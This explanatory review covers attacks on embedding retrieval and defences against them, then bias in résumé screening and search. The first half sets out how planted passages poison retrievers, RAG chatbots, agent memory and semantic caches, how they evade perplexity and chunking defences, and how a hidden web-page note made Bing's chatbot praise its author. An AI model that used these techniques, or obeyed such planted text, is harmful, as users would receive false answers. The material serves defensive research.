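Contriever, an encoder that many researchers use in poisoning experiments, is unusually vulnerable. In the topic test, one planted passage reached its top ten results for every unseen query.

Part of the reason is that Contriever uses the dot product instead of cosine similarity. The dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so an attacker can raise a passage's score without bringing it closer to the query's meaning. For example, if a query and a legitimate document both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.936, the document scores 0.936. A planted passage with a similarity of only 0.4 but a length of 3 scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and ranks above it. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths, so a longer vector doesn't raise the score. Among the nine encoders, those that used the dot product were generally more vulnerable, so an attack's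 success on Contriever is weak evidence that it would work on other encoders.

Li and colleagues compared newer encoders built from chatbot-type models with Contriever and BGE-M3, which have the older design. They planted 50 passages in each of three collections and aimed them at queries on all subjects. The table gives the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results.

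| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This test, in which the newer encoders look much safer, combined the older HotFlip attack with the hardest target. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE on the smallest Qwen3 encoder, it succeeded in every test that targeted a single query, and the topic attack worked about as well as it did on the average older model. Larger models seem somewhat harder to attack. In Li and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the success rate was 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.0% for the largest.

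GTE's perfect record is hard to explain because its developers haven't published the details of its training. Li and colleagues treat the cause as an open question. It would be useful to know whether GTE also resists a stronger attack on a single topic.

### An attacker who can't see inside the encoder

Planted passages largely fail against an encoder they weren't written for. Li and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight encoders, and the success rate was always below 1%, even against Contriever.

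An attacker who can query the encoder has a much better chance. In the *TROPT* test, the attacker couldn't see the internals of OpenAI's encoder but could get an embedding for any text, which was enough to improve the passages step by step. The attacker still has to know or guess which encoder the target uses.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, study an attacker who sees even less, only the top ten documents for each search. The attacker collects many of these lists, trains a substitute encoder to rank documents in a similar way, and uses its gradients to improve the planted document. The planted document also borrows text from documents relevant to the query. Wei and colleagues tested the attack on a system with both a retriever and a second ranking model, and report better results than earlier attacks, especially for documents that started far down the ranking. Training the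 substitute requires many searches, however, which the operator may notice.

### Splitting and reranking as obstacles

The main objection to this research is that most experiments use a simpler system than companies do. The planted passage goes into the index whole, and the retriever alone determines the ranking. Many deployed systems split documents into chunks and rerank the results, so a passage that the retriever ranks highly may still not reach the top of the final results.

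In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (June 2026), Nie, Li and colleagues ran three published attacks on chatbots that answer from retrieved passages. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot gave the attacker's answer. With only a retriever, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time. When the researchers added chunking and a reranker, the rate fell to between 12% and 37%.

To see how much chunking contributed, they compared the best chunk's similarity to the query with that of the whole document:

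signal retention = highest score of any chunk / score of the whole document

If the whole document scores 0.80 and its best chunk only 0.26, the retention is about 0.33. With chunks of 128 characters, the three attacks had median retentions between 0.30 and 0.34. Nie and colleagues found that a chunk needed about 0.70 to have a good chance of getting through the reranker.

A reranker is an obstacle because it tends to rank passages higher if they answer the question directly, and a string of words that only has the right embedding doesn't answer it.

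However, an attacker can plan for both steps. Nie and colleagues wrote passages in which each chunk makes sense by itself and seems to answer the question, then optimised them for different ways of splitting the text and for a substitute reranker. The success rate went back up to between 89% and 96%, compared with about 14% when they optimised only for similarity.

Small chunks still gave some protection. With 128-character chunks, the new attack succeeded about 80% to 86% of the time. With late chunking, the rate fell to between 70% and 77%. In this method, the encoder processes the whole document before the system splits it into chunks, so each chunk's embedding also reflects the surrounding text, which dilutes the planted material.

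Chunking may be a weaker obstacle than these results suggest. A chunk of 128 characters is about 20 words, much shorter than the 512 tokens that many encoders can take. GASLITE's passages are about as long as ordinary web passages, so a system with 512-token chunks would probably leave them whole. Reranking looks like a more serious problem for GASLITE, but Ben-Tov and Sharif's main tests measured the retriever alone. Nie and colleagues knew the target questions in advance, so their results don't show how well an attacker could get a passage past a reranker for any question on a topic.

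The objection therefore applies mainly to attacks that rely on gibberish. A fraudster who writes a clear answer to a common question, with the wrong phone number in it, produces the kind of text that both the retriever and the reranker are designed to rank highly.

### Filters for strange text

The simplest defence is to look for passages that don't read like normal language. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and random-looking words usually score high. A search engine can reject documents whose perplexity is above a set limit before indexing them.

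Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, found that filtering by perplexity works only against some attacks. In their tests on Natural Questions, ordinary documents had a perplexity of 143, while documents that HotFlip had optimised for Contriever scored 989, so a filter could catch them easily. But planted documents scored lower than ordinary ones when the attacker simply inserted the query into the document (119) or used a language model to rewrite the document to match the query (74).

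Even an optimised passage can get past a filter for unusual wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for such wording to GASLITE, and the new passages kept most of their success after filtering. They made a similar change to evade a filter that rejects unusually long vectors, which is meant to catch attacks on dot-product encoders. Both changes slightly reduced the passages' ability to rank highly.

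### RAGPart, RAGMask and ProGRank

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences based on how a document gets its score. For both, they assumed that a planted document's high score comes from text in a few places, whereas a legitimate document is relevant throughout.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and embeds them separately. With five fragments, for example, it can average the embeddings three at a time, which gives ten versions of the document's embedding. It then searches each set of versions separately and returns the documents that appear in the most result lists.

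Suppose two of the five fragments contain planted text. Three of the ten combinations include both, six include only one, and one includes neither. If averaging makes a single bad fragment harmless, as the defence assumes, the attacker controls only three of the ten votes. If three fragments contain planted text, seven combinations include at least two, and the attacker has a majority.

After the search, RAGMask takes a shortlist of documents, hides one short stretch of each at a time, and measures the document's similarity to the query again. If the score drops sharply, say from 0.85 to 0.55, the system removes that stretch before ranking the document. Hiding a few words of a legitimate document should make little difference because the rest of the text is on the same subject. The method might therefore wrongly lower the rank of a long document with a single relevant sentence, such as a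 manual that mentions an error code once.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask with four encoders, on collections of about 2.7 million and 58,000 documents. The attacker added text to documents unrelated to a query so that they would appear in the query's results. Both defences reduced the success of all four kinds of attack, including the readable ones that had got past the perplexity filter. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary search. RAGMask has to run the encoder many times for each query, whereas RAGPart does most of its computation in advance but needs a larger index.

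*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for another sign of optimised text. The program makes small random changes, such as hiding some of a passage's tokens or switching off parts of the encoder. After each change, it calculates how sensitive the passage's score is to a small set of the encoder's parameters. The results should stay similar for a passage that wasn't optimised, but vary more for one whose score depends on a few carefully chosen words. The program moves passages with more variable results down the list.

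In experiments testing the ProGRank defence, attacks made an undefended chatbot give the false answer in an average of 68% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset. ProGRank reduced this to between 0% and 3%. When the attackers tailored their passages to get around the defence, the rate was between 2% and 5%.

These results come from a very small test, with 100 queries per dataset and only 50 genuine passages competing with the planted ones for each query. ProGRank took about 4.7 seconds per query, compared with a few milliseconds for LinkedIn's retriever, so a large search engine could use it only on a short list of candidates, if at all. ProGRank also made some answers worse when there was no attack. The chatbot's score for correct answers fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, although it rose slightly on Natural Questions.

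### Poison spread over several documents

The chunk-aware attack from June 2026 should be hard for RAGPart to stop. If the attacker writes every part of a document to match the query, no fragments are clean enough to outvote the bad ones. RAGMask would also work poorly, since hiding one stretch leaves plenty of relevant text. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop, for example, a document that answers "what is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Berlin", because retrievers learn which texts have similar meanings, and this document is about the capital of France.

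Other defences compare the retrieved documents with one another. Attackers often plant several versions of the same claim, and these tend to have similar wording and embeddings. A system can group the results by similarity and treat a tight cluster as suspicious.

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid this. A language model writes several passages that support the same false answer in different styles and for different reasons, and a program checks that they don't share too much wording. Another passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, without naming that answer, and then claims that a later check supports the false one. To a reader or a chatbot, the passages look like independent sources that agree.

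In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested their attack on a chatbot with no protection and with each of eight defences, using two collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. The attack did at least as well as earlier ones in most of these settings, and it gained the most against defences that look for clusters or contradictions. They did not test it against RAGPart, RAGMask or ProGRank. None of those three looks for clusters, so spreading the claim over several documents wouldn't by itself defeat them. But the attack's passages are also fluent and relevant throughout, which removes much of what RAGPart and RAGMask look for.

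Controlling who can add documents may be more effective. A company can require a named employee to approve changes to the pages that give its bank details, and a search engine can limit how many results come from new or unknown sources. Neither measure depends on recognising false text. Both are much harder to apply to a public forum or the open web, which are meant to let strangers contribute.

### Agent memory

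Some AI agents save notes from earlier tasks and use embeddings to find them. If an agent saves text from emails or web pages, an outsider can plant a note without access to the memory itself. The planted note may compete with only a few hundred others instead of eight million, and the agent may retrieve it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. AgentPoison, an earlier attack that Nie and colleagues describe, pairs a planted document with a trigger to make the system more likely to retrieve it. The document can then go unnoticed during ordinary use and testing. An agent that records the source of every note could at least give less weight to notes from strangers.

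### Semantic caches

A semantic cache saves a chatbot's answers and reuses them for similar questions, which is cheaper than generating new ones. It compares the embedding of each new question with those of earlier questions and returns a saved answer if the similarity is above a threshold. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the threshold is 0.95 and an attacker has asked a question whose embedding is (0.707, 0.707). Users whose questions are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would both get the attacker's saved answer, since each question has a similarity of 0.99 with the attacker's. The attacker still has to get the chatbot to produce a harmful answer, but that answer only has to pass the similarity threshold and doesn't have to outrank any honest documents. Keeping a separate cache for each customer would prevent this, but fewer answers would be reused.

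### Manipulation of live search

Google has long had to deal with link schemes, and outside text has also ended up in AI search products. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite two well-known cases. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews repeated as advice an old Reddit joke about putting glue in pizza sauce. In 2023, the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a hidden note to his web page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to call him a time travel expert, and it did.

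Neither case required an optimised embedding. The joke was about pizza and Riedl's page was about Riedl, so both were relevant to the searches that found them. There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone using a method like GASLITE against a live search engine. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary bad result, and the operator would have little reason to announce it.

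Google would be a difficult target, since embedding similarity is only one of its many ranking signals and outsiders can't download its encoder. A company that searches its own wiki with an encoder anyone can download may rank pages by embedding similarity alone, and any employee with editing rights can add a page.

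## Does matching by similarity discriminate between people?

Matching by similarity can discriminate between people. In several experiments, changing only the name on a résumé made the résumé drop off the shortlist for a job. The best-known study, from 2024, found that three embedding models usually favoured names associated with white people over names associated with Black people. Later results are less consistent. Different models favour different groups, and swapping one white woman's name for another's can move a résumé about as far as changing the apparent race. Outsiders can rarely test the software that employers buy, so the size of the effect there is mostly unknown.

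### How a name moves a résumé

The name at the top of a résumé contributes its own tokens to the embedding. It also affects the numbers for the other words, because an encoder computes them partly from the surrounding text. The name may therefore move the résumé closer to or further from a job description, even though nobody asked the model to judge the person.

In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) measured such shifts in 14 models. They took short film summaries, replaced the names of people and countries at random, and compared 20 versions of each summary. A model unaffected by names would give all the versions a cosine similarity of 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, with 0.71 for the widely downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A film summary may repeat its characters' names many times, so a single name at the top of a résumé probably has a much smaller effect.

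These shifts become discrimination if they tend to count against the same group. An encoder learns from ordinary text which words occur together. If that text mentions nurses mostly alongside women's names, for example, the encoder may place a nursing vacancy slightly closer to women's résumés.

Deleting the name from a résumé leaves proxies, which are other clues that correlate with sex or race. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) cites research in which women's résumés were more likely to contain words like "cared" or "volunteered", while men's were more likely to contain words like "repaired" or "competed". It also mentions an Amazon recruiting tool that discriminated against graduates of all-women's colleges.

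### How much a small gap matters

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the top 10%. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts the cut-off at about 0.626. An applicant who scores 0.627 ranks about 89th. If a different name lowers their score by 0.003, to 0.624, they rank about 115th and the recruiter never reads their résumé.

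Suppose half of the applicants belong to a group whose names lower their similarity scores by 0.003. The recruiter reads 8.7% of this group's résumés and 11.3% of the others'. The ratio, 0.77, fails the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The 0.003 reduction is only about a fifteenth of the average gap in scores that Wilson and Caliskan found between résumés from the right and the wrong occupation. The same reduction would have less effect if the scores were more spread out.

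### The 2024 résumé audit

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They put a first name at the top of each résumé, always with the last name Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. The study used 120 first names, and the main tests used 80 of them, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

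Three embedding models then scored the résumés against each job description by cosine similarity, averaged over ten wordings of the search instruction. The researchers selected the top 10% for each job. Every résumé appeared in the pool once with each name, so an unbiased model would select each group equally often.

They checked this with a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the groups. For example, if the model selects 160 résumés, the expected split is 80 with men's names and 80 with women's. If it picks 93 and 67, the result is 13²/80 + 13²/80 ≈ 4.2, which is above 3.84, the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with two groups.

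With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison. The table gives the percentage of tests that significantly favoured each group.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men and Black men | 100 | 0 | 0 |
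| Black women and Black men | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White women and Black women | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| White men and white women | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |

The 85.1% therefore means that white names did significantly better in 23 of 27 tests. It doesn't mean that a white applicant beats a Black one 85.1% of the time, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The 8.6% and 6.3% in the same row don't correspond to whole numbers of tests, so the paper may contain a small reporting error.

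Black men did worst. Looking at race or sex alone would have hidden this, because the models had no consistent preference between white men and white women but usually ranked Black women above Black men. The preferences also didn't match the make-up of each occupation's workforce. Women hold about 15% of jobs in the study's engineering category, but one model favoured women's names there. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as a general default instead of applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

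A chi-square test also assumes independent observations, but each résumé appeared 80 times under different names and was considered for many similar jobs. The tests may therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is, although this is unlikely to explain why white men were favored over Black men in all 27.

#### Common names and short résumés

Wilson and Caliskan chose white names for their main tests that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of training text as the names of Black men, to reflect the US population. When they used white names that were equally common, the result reversed. Black names did significantly better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

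The models may therefore favour names more for being familiar than for being associated with white people. A Black applicant with a rare name would still rank lower, but the remedy would change, because an employer who corrected only for race would still penalise other people with unusual names.

Cutting each résumé to a name and a job title raised the share of tests with a significant gender difference from 63.0% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured women. With the shortened résumés, White names led in 62.9% of tests and Black names in 33.3%. A name makes up more of a short text, so its greater influence makes sense, but it is less clear why the influence would change direction.

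The three models are now old. They were among the best open embedding models in April 2024, and all derive from Mistral-7B, released in 2023. The study shows that this kind of ranking can discriminate, but the results are poor evidence about which groups a current model favours.

### Audits of other models

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial embedding models with synthetic and real résumés and 154 job postings. The favoured group depended on the model. With Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, white women were the largest group in the top 10% of résumés for 48% of postings, and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's mistral-embed, white men were the largest group for 73% of postings, and white women for 5%. If the models had no preference, each of the four groups would be the largest for about a quarter of postings.

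They also counted how often a résumé in the top five dropped out after they changed the name to suggest a different sex or race. This happened 46% of the time on average, but changing a name within the same group had a very similar effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces also removed 73% of the résumés in mistral-embed's top five.

A high dropout rate therefore doesn't prove discrimination, because a model that reacts strongly to any change would also have one. A gap between the dropout rates for opposite changes is better evidence. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the résumés that had been in the top five, while the opposite change removed 28%. If the model were only unstable, the two rates should be about the same.

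Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, compared how swapping names and making other edits affect scores from ColBERTv2, a retriever that keeps an embedding for each token and adds up the best match for each word of the query. Swapping names changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for edits with invented strings and only 1.5% for edits to numbers. A name's apparent race and sex helped to predict its effect, but so did its letters, and the two are hard to separate because names from the same group are often spelled alike. The exact percentages are uncertain because this comparison used only five pairs of each kind of edit.

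#### Results close to zero

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, August 2026) reported little sign of bias. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup in India. A language model wrote 100 résumés for each of five jobs and added signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. An embedding model then ranked the résumés by cosine similarity.

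The nine signals changed the average score by between 0.0013 and 0.0074, well within the audit's tolerance of 0.02. But candidates moved four or five places on average, and 8% to 16% of those in the top ten fell out of it. None of the measured differences in who stayed on the shortlist was significant after correction for the number of tests.

This result doesn't rule out discrimination, because the tolerance is nearly seven times the 0.003 gap that broke the four-fifths rule in the example above. In the published figures, as many candidates entered the top ten as left it, which suggests that the team gave all 100 candidates the same signal and ranked them against one another. If so, the test compared women only with other women, and the rankings couldn't show whether women rank below men.

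Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, found that whether adapting a model for job matching affected gender bias depended on the training method. Yadav, who works for the staffing company Randstad, used 99,000 real biographies to measure how similar men's and women's embeddings were within each of 28 professions. Training the model to sort relevant from irrelevant pairs made no significant difference to this similarity. Training it to imitate another model's output, called knowledge distillation, lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.60.

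That drop may not mean more bias, because distillation could move all embeddings further apart, which would also make men's biographies less similar to one another. After removing such overall changes, Yadav found that the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed. A separate test of stereotypes suggested more bias in the distilled models, but neither test measured who would rank higher for a job.

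Yadav also shows how easily an audit can produce a false alarm. An early version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from only a few thousand people. This error made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look almost impossible to get by chance.

Audits of text-generating models have also found small effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias between groups when models matched applicants to a clear job description. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models and found that being listed first helped applicants as much as any demographic difference. These results are weak evidence about embedding models, which score each résumé separately and so can't favour the first one on a list. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study also nearly always recognised an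 obvious audit. An embedding model gives a text the same embedding whether or not the text is part of a test, so it won't behave better during an audit.

### Removing gender from the text

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. They first trained a small neural network to guess each applicant's sex from a biography's embedding and some structured details, such as education and languages. The network was right 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies.

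They then used versions without names, pronouns and titles. Accuracy fell to between 75% and 80%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. It was highest with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, perhaps because that model captures more of the subtle differences in wording. The network also had the structured details, which may explain some of the remaining accuracy.

To see what this does to hiring, the researchers trained another network to predict suitability scores. They deliberately used scores that favoured men, because a company's past decisions may contain the same bias. They also tried adversarial training, in which one branch of the network predicts the score and another tries to guess the applicant's sex. The shared part of the network learns to help the first branch and hinder the second by minimising

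L_score − λ × L_gender

L_score and L_gender measure the errors of the two branches, and λ sets the weight given to hiding gender. The table shows the ratio of the less common sex to the more common one among the 100 highest-scoring applicants. A ratio of 1.00 means 50 of each, and 0.25 means 20 of one and 80 of the other.

| Embedding model | Original text | Original text, adversarial training | Gendered words removed | Gendered words removed, adversarial training |
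|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| MPNet | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Removing gendered words worked better than adversarial training on the original text for all nine models. Combining the two gave mixed results and made the top 100 less balanced for three of the four models in the table. The low ratios in the first column come largely from the biased scores, so they don't show what would happen if an employer ranked applicants by cosine similarity alone. Adversarial training wouldn't help that employer, because it changes only the network that uses the embeddings, and the stored embeddings still reveal gender.

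Manchanda and Shivaswamy propose a similar remedy, in which a language model deletes names before the encoder processes the text. This needs no retraining. They also suggest removing places and organisations where appropriate, but on a résumé the names of universities and past employers are often evidence that someone can do the job.

The training data also matter. In *ConFit v2* (2025), adding gender to the training résumés of a job-matching model widened the gender gap in its rankings by about 6% to 10%, depending on the training method. Men had submitted 72% of those résumés.

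### From the laboratory to a real vacancy

Most audits use names that clearly suggest one group, but many real names don't. A test with the 20 most distinctive names for Black men may therefore overstate the average effect on Black applicants. It could also miss some of the harm, because real résumés contain other clues to race. When Seshadri and colleagues added matching awards, clubs and volunteering, changing a résumé from white to Black increased removals from the shortlist by an average of 16 percentage points. Changing one from Black to white increased removals by only 3 points.

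Hiring software also does more than compare two embeddings. It may filter by location or salary, rerank the shortlist with another model, or hide names from the start. Any of these steps could reduce the bias or add to it. People can change the outcome too. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters at the recruitment company Jobindex see a list of recommended candidates but can ignore it and search the database themselves.

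Some evidence comes from real products, though little of it concerns embeddings. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites earlier studies that found gender disparities in résumé ranking, in searches for workers on online labour platforms and in who saw advertisements for highly paid jobs. Wilson and Caliskan mention a 2021 audit, done with the vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, but they caution that its assumptions make it hard to generalise. The lawsuits against the software companies Workday and Eightfold may make more of this evidence public.

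### Three ways to be fair

Even with full access to a system, auditors would have to decide what counts as a fair ranking. One option is equal selection, which means that the same share of each group reaches the shortlist. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this. To check for equal selection, an auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and who was selected.

Equal exposure also depends on the order, since recruiters give more attention to the top of a list. One common formula gives the person at rank r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), so the first four places have weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If two men come first and two women follow, selection is equal, but the men get 1.63 units of exposure and the women 0.93. Putting the women second and third narrows the gap to 1.43 for the men and 1.13 for the women.

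Equal accuracy, often called equal opportunity, means that qualified people have the same chance of being shortlisted whatever their group. This can conflict with equal selection. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 20 of the men and 10 of the women are qualified, and the shortlist has 12 places, all filled by qualified people. If six men and six women are shortlisted, selection is equal, but only 30% of the qualified men are chosen, compared with 60% of the qualified women. If eight men and four women are shortlisted, 40% of the qualified people in each group are chosen, but men are twice as likely as women to be selected overall.

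In the nine-model study, with BERT embeddings and gendered words removed, adversarial training raised the selection ratio from 0.72 to 0.75, which looks fairer. The published rates imply that 49 men and 51 women belonged in the top 100. The system found 40 of those men and 34 of the women before adversarial training, and 45 men and 35 women afterwards, so nearly all of the improvement went to men.

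Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could measure this because their synthetic data included unbiased scores. Employers usually have no unbiased record of who is qualified, which is why *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) uses equal selection. If an employer relies on past hiring decisions instead, and those decisions were biased against women, too few women will count as qualified, and the system will pass the test while repeating the bias.

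A name-swap test compares two résumés that differ only in the name, so it needs no information about who is qualified. But a system could pass it perfectly and still select far fewer women, for example by favouring résumés that say "repaired" over those that say "cared" when either word would describe someone who can do the job.

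## Does similarity search favour some sources, views and answers?

Similarity search favours some documents for reasons other than how well they answer the question. In experiments published in 2026, retrievers favoured news articles that matched the politics of the question, passages containing the answer the model was already biased towards, text written by a language model, and documents with the key information in a particular place. Nobody had planted anything to cause this. The political effect is small in any one search, but the position of the key information can make a large difference.

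### Politics in the question

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested whether the political slant of a question changes which articles a retriever returns. Any difference could also come from a collection that leans one way, or from people on the left and right asking about different things, so they had to rule out both.

They used about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a site that groups coverage of the same story by outlets with different leanings, and kept only groups with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. They then gave a language model a centrist article on each of 1,000 stories, and used it to identify the article's angles, such as economics or fairness, and to generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning question for each angle. This produced 3,723 pairs of questions. For a proposal to raise the US minimum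 wage to $10.10, the left-leaning question about fairness was whether the rise would reduce inequality and poverty, and the right-leaning one was whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

For each question, they calculated the lean of the top ten results:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

The gap is the lean for the right-leaning question minus the lean for its left-leaning partner. To control for relevance, the researchers counted a pair only if both questions retrieved another article about the same story. They also tested real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals questions and one for asking conservatives.

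| Retriever | Gap, matched questions | Gap, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| BM25 (matches words only) | 0.043 | 0.195 |

Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a gap of 0.023 is equivalent to one such replacement in every nine or so pairs of searches, and a gap of 0.045 is equivalent to one in every four or five.

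The Reddit figures look larger partly because they cover only the articles that two language models judged relevant, typically about two per search. Across all ten top results, the gap was at most about 0.06. Liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different subjects, so the matched questions are better evidence about the retrievers.

The cause could be vocabulary, since partisan questions share words with partisan articles. Tang and colleagues scored each question for partisan wording and adjusted for it statistically. Most of the gap for the matched questions remained, so they conclude that the embeddings capture political identity as well as vocabulary. The result for BM25, an older method that only matches words, casts doubt on this conclusion. Vocabulary must explain BM25's whole gap, yet the same adjustment reduced that gap only from 0.043 to 0.038, so the adjustment evidently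 misses much of the effect of wording. A simple classifier could usually identify a question's lean from its embedding, but that doesn't prove that the lean affects the ranking.

### The answer the model expects

An encoder built from a language model keeps some of that model's knowledge, and the embedding of a question may already point towards a particular answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, call this search-by-answer bias. One of their test questions asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. A program made two passages from a template, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question, so a retriever that selected passages only for being about Roy's citizenship would not favour either.

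To find out what each retriever expected, the researchers attached the original language model's word-prediction layer to it and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

If the model gives India a probability of 0.6 and Bulgaria 0.002, x is about 5.7. The study used 1,000 questions per retriever, all with x above zero. In a harder test, a passage that contained the expected answer but was about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", competed with the passage about Bulgarian citizenship. The table shows how often five of the eight retrievers preferred the passage with the expected answer.

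| Retriever | Both passages address the question | Only the other passage addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

Without any bias, the first column would be about 50% and the second 0%. The preference was stronger when the model's confidence in its answer was higher. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it reached 99% in the half of the questions with the highest x. The rates would probably be lower for ordinary searches, because the researchers left out questions where the model didn't favour the standard answer.

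Favouring India is harmless here because the passage about Bulgaria is false. The bias matters more when a question has several correct answers. Avigad and colleagues also tested such questions on real passages, and every retriever they evaluated favoured evidence for the answer it had already learned. A doctor searching for treatments for a condition might therefore see several results about the best-known treatment before one about a newer alternative.

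Changed facts could cause a similar problem. If a company replaced its chief executive after the encoder was trained, the encoder may still favour pages that name the old one. Avigad and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it. It would be worth testing, because people often use search when a language model's knowledge is out of date.

### Text written by a language model

Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that retrievers tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Two studies from 2026 looked for the stage of training that produces this tendency.

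Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, searched two collections that contained both the original passages and versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2. After its initial training on unlabelled text, the retrieval model Contriever slightly favoured the human versions. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, it ranked the human version of the correct document first for 27.7% of queries and the machine version first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, where people have marked which passages answer each query, it favoured the machine versions, with 31.0% for the machine version and 24.0% for the human one. MS MARCO dates from 2016, so Contriever is very unlikely to have learned this preference from machine-written examples in it.

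Xion and Nejdl write that this training consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but their figures are more mixed. After training on MS MARCO, machine-written versions came first more often than human-written ones in seven of eight combinations of model and collection. But in three of the eight, the preference for machine-written text was weaker after training than before.

The training text also affects which version ranks first. When trained on human-written passages from Natural Questions instead, Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of queries and the machine version first for 14.6%. Training it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages changed these figures to 22.1% and 36.7%. As more of the web becomes machine-written, retrievers trained on it may increasingly favour such text.

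*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection. On MS MARCO, machine text made up 51% to 56% of their top five results, weighted towards higher ranks, and the highest share on any collection was 67%. General-purpose encoders varied. GTE favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

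Their explanation is that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent than the rest, with lower perplexity. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same way, so a retriever that learns to score fluent text higher also scores machine text higher. The direct evidence for this is weak. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl found that the lower-perplexity version scored higher only about half the time or less.

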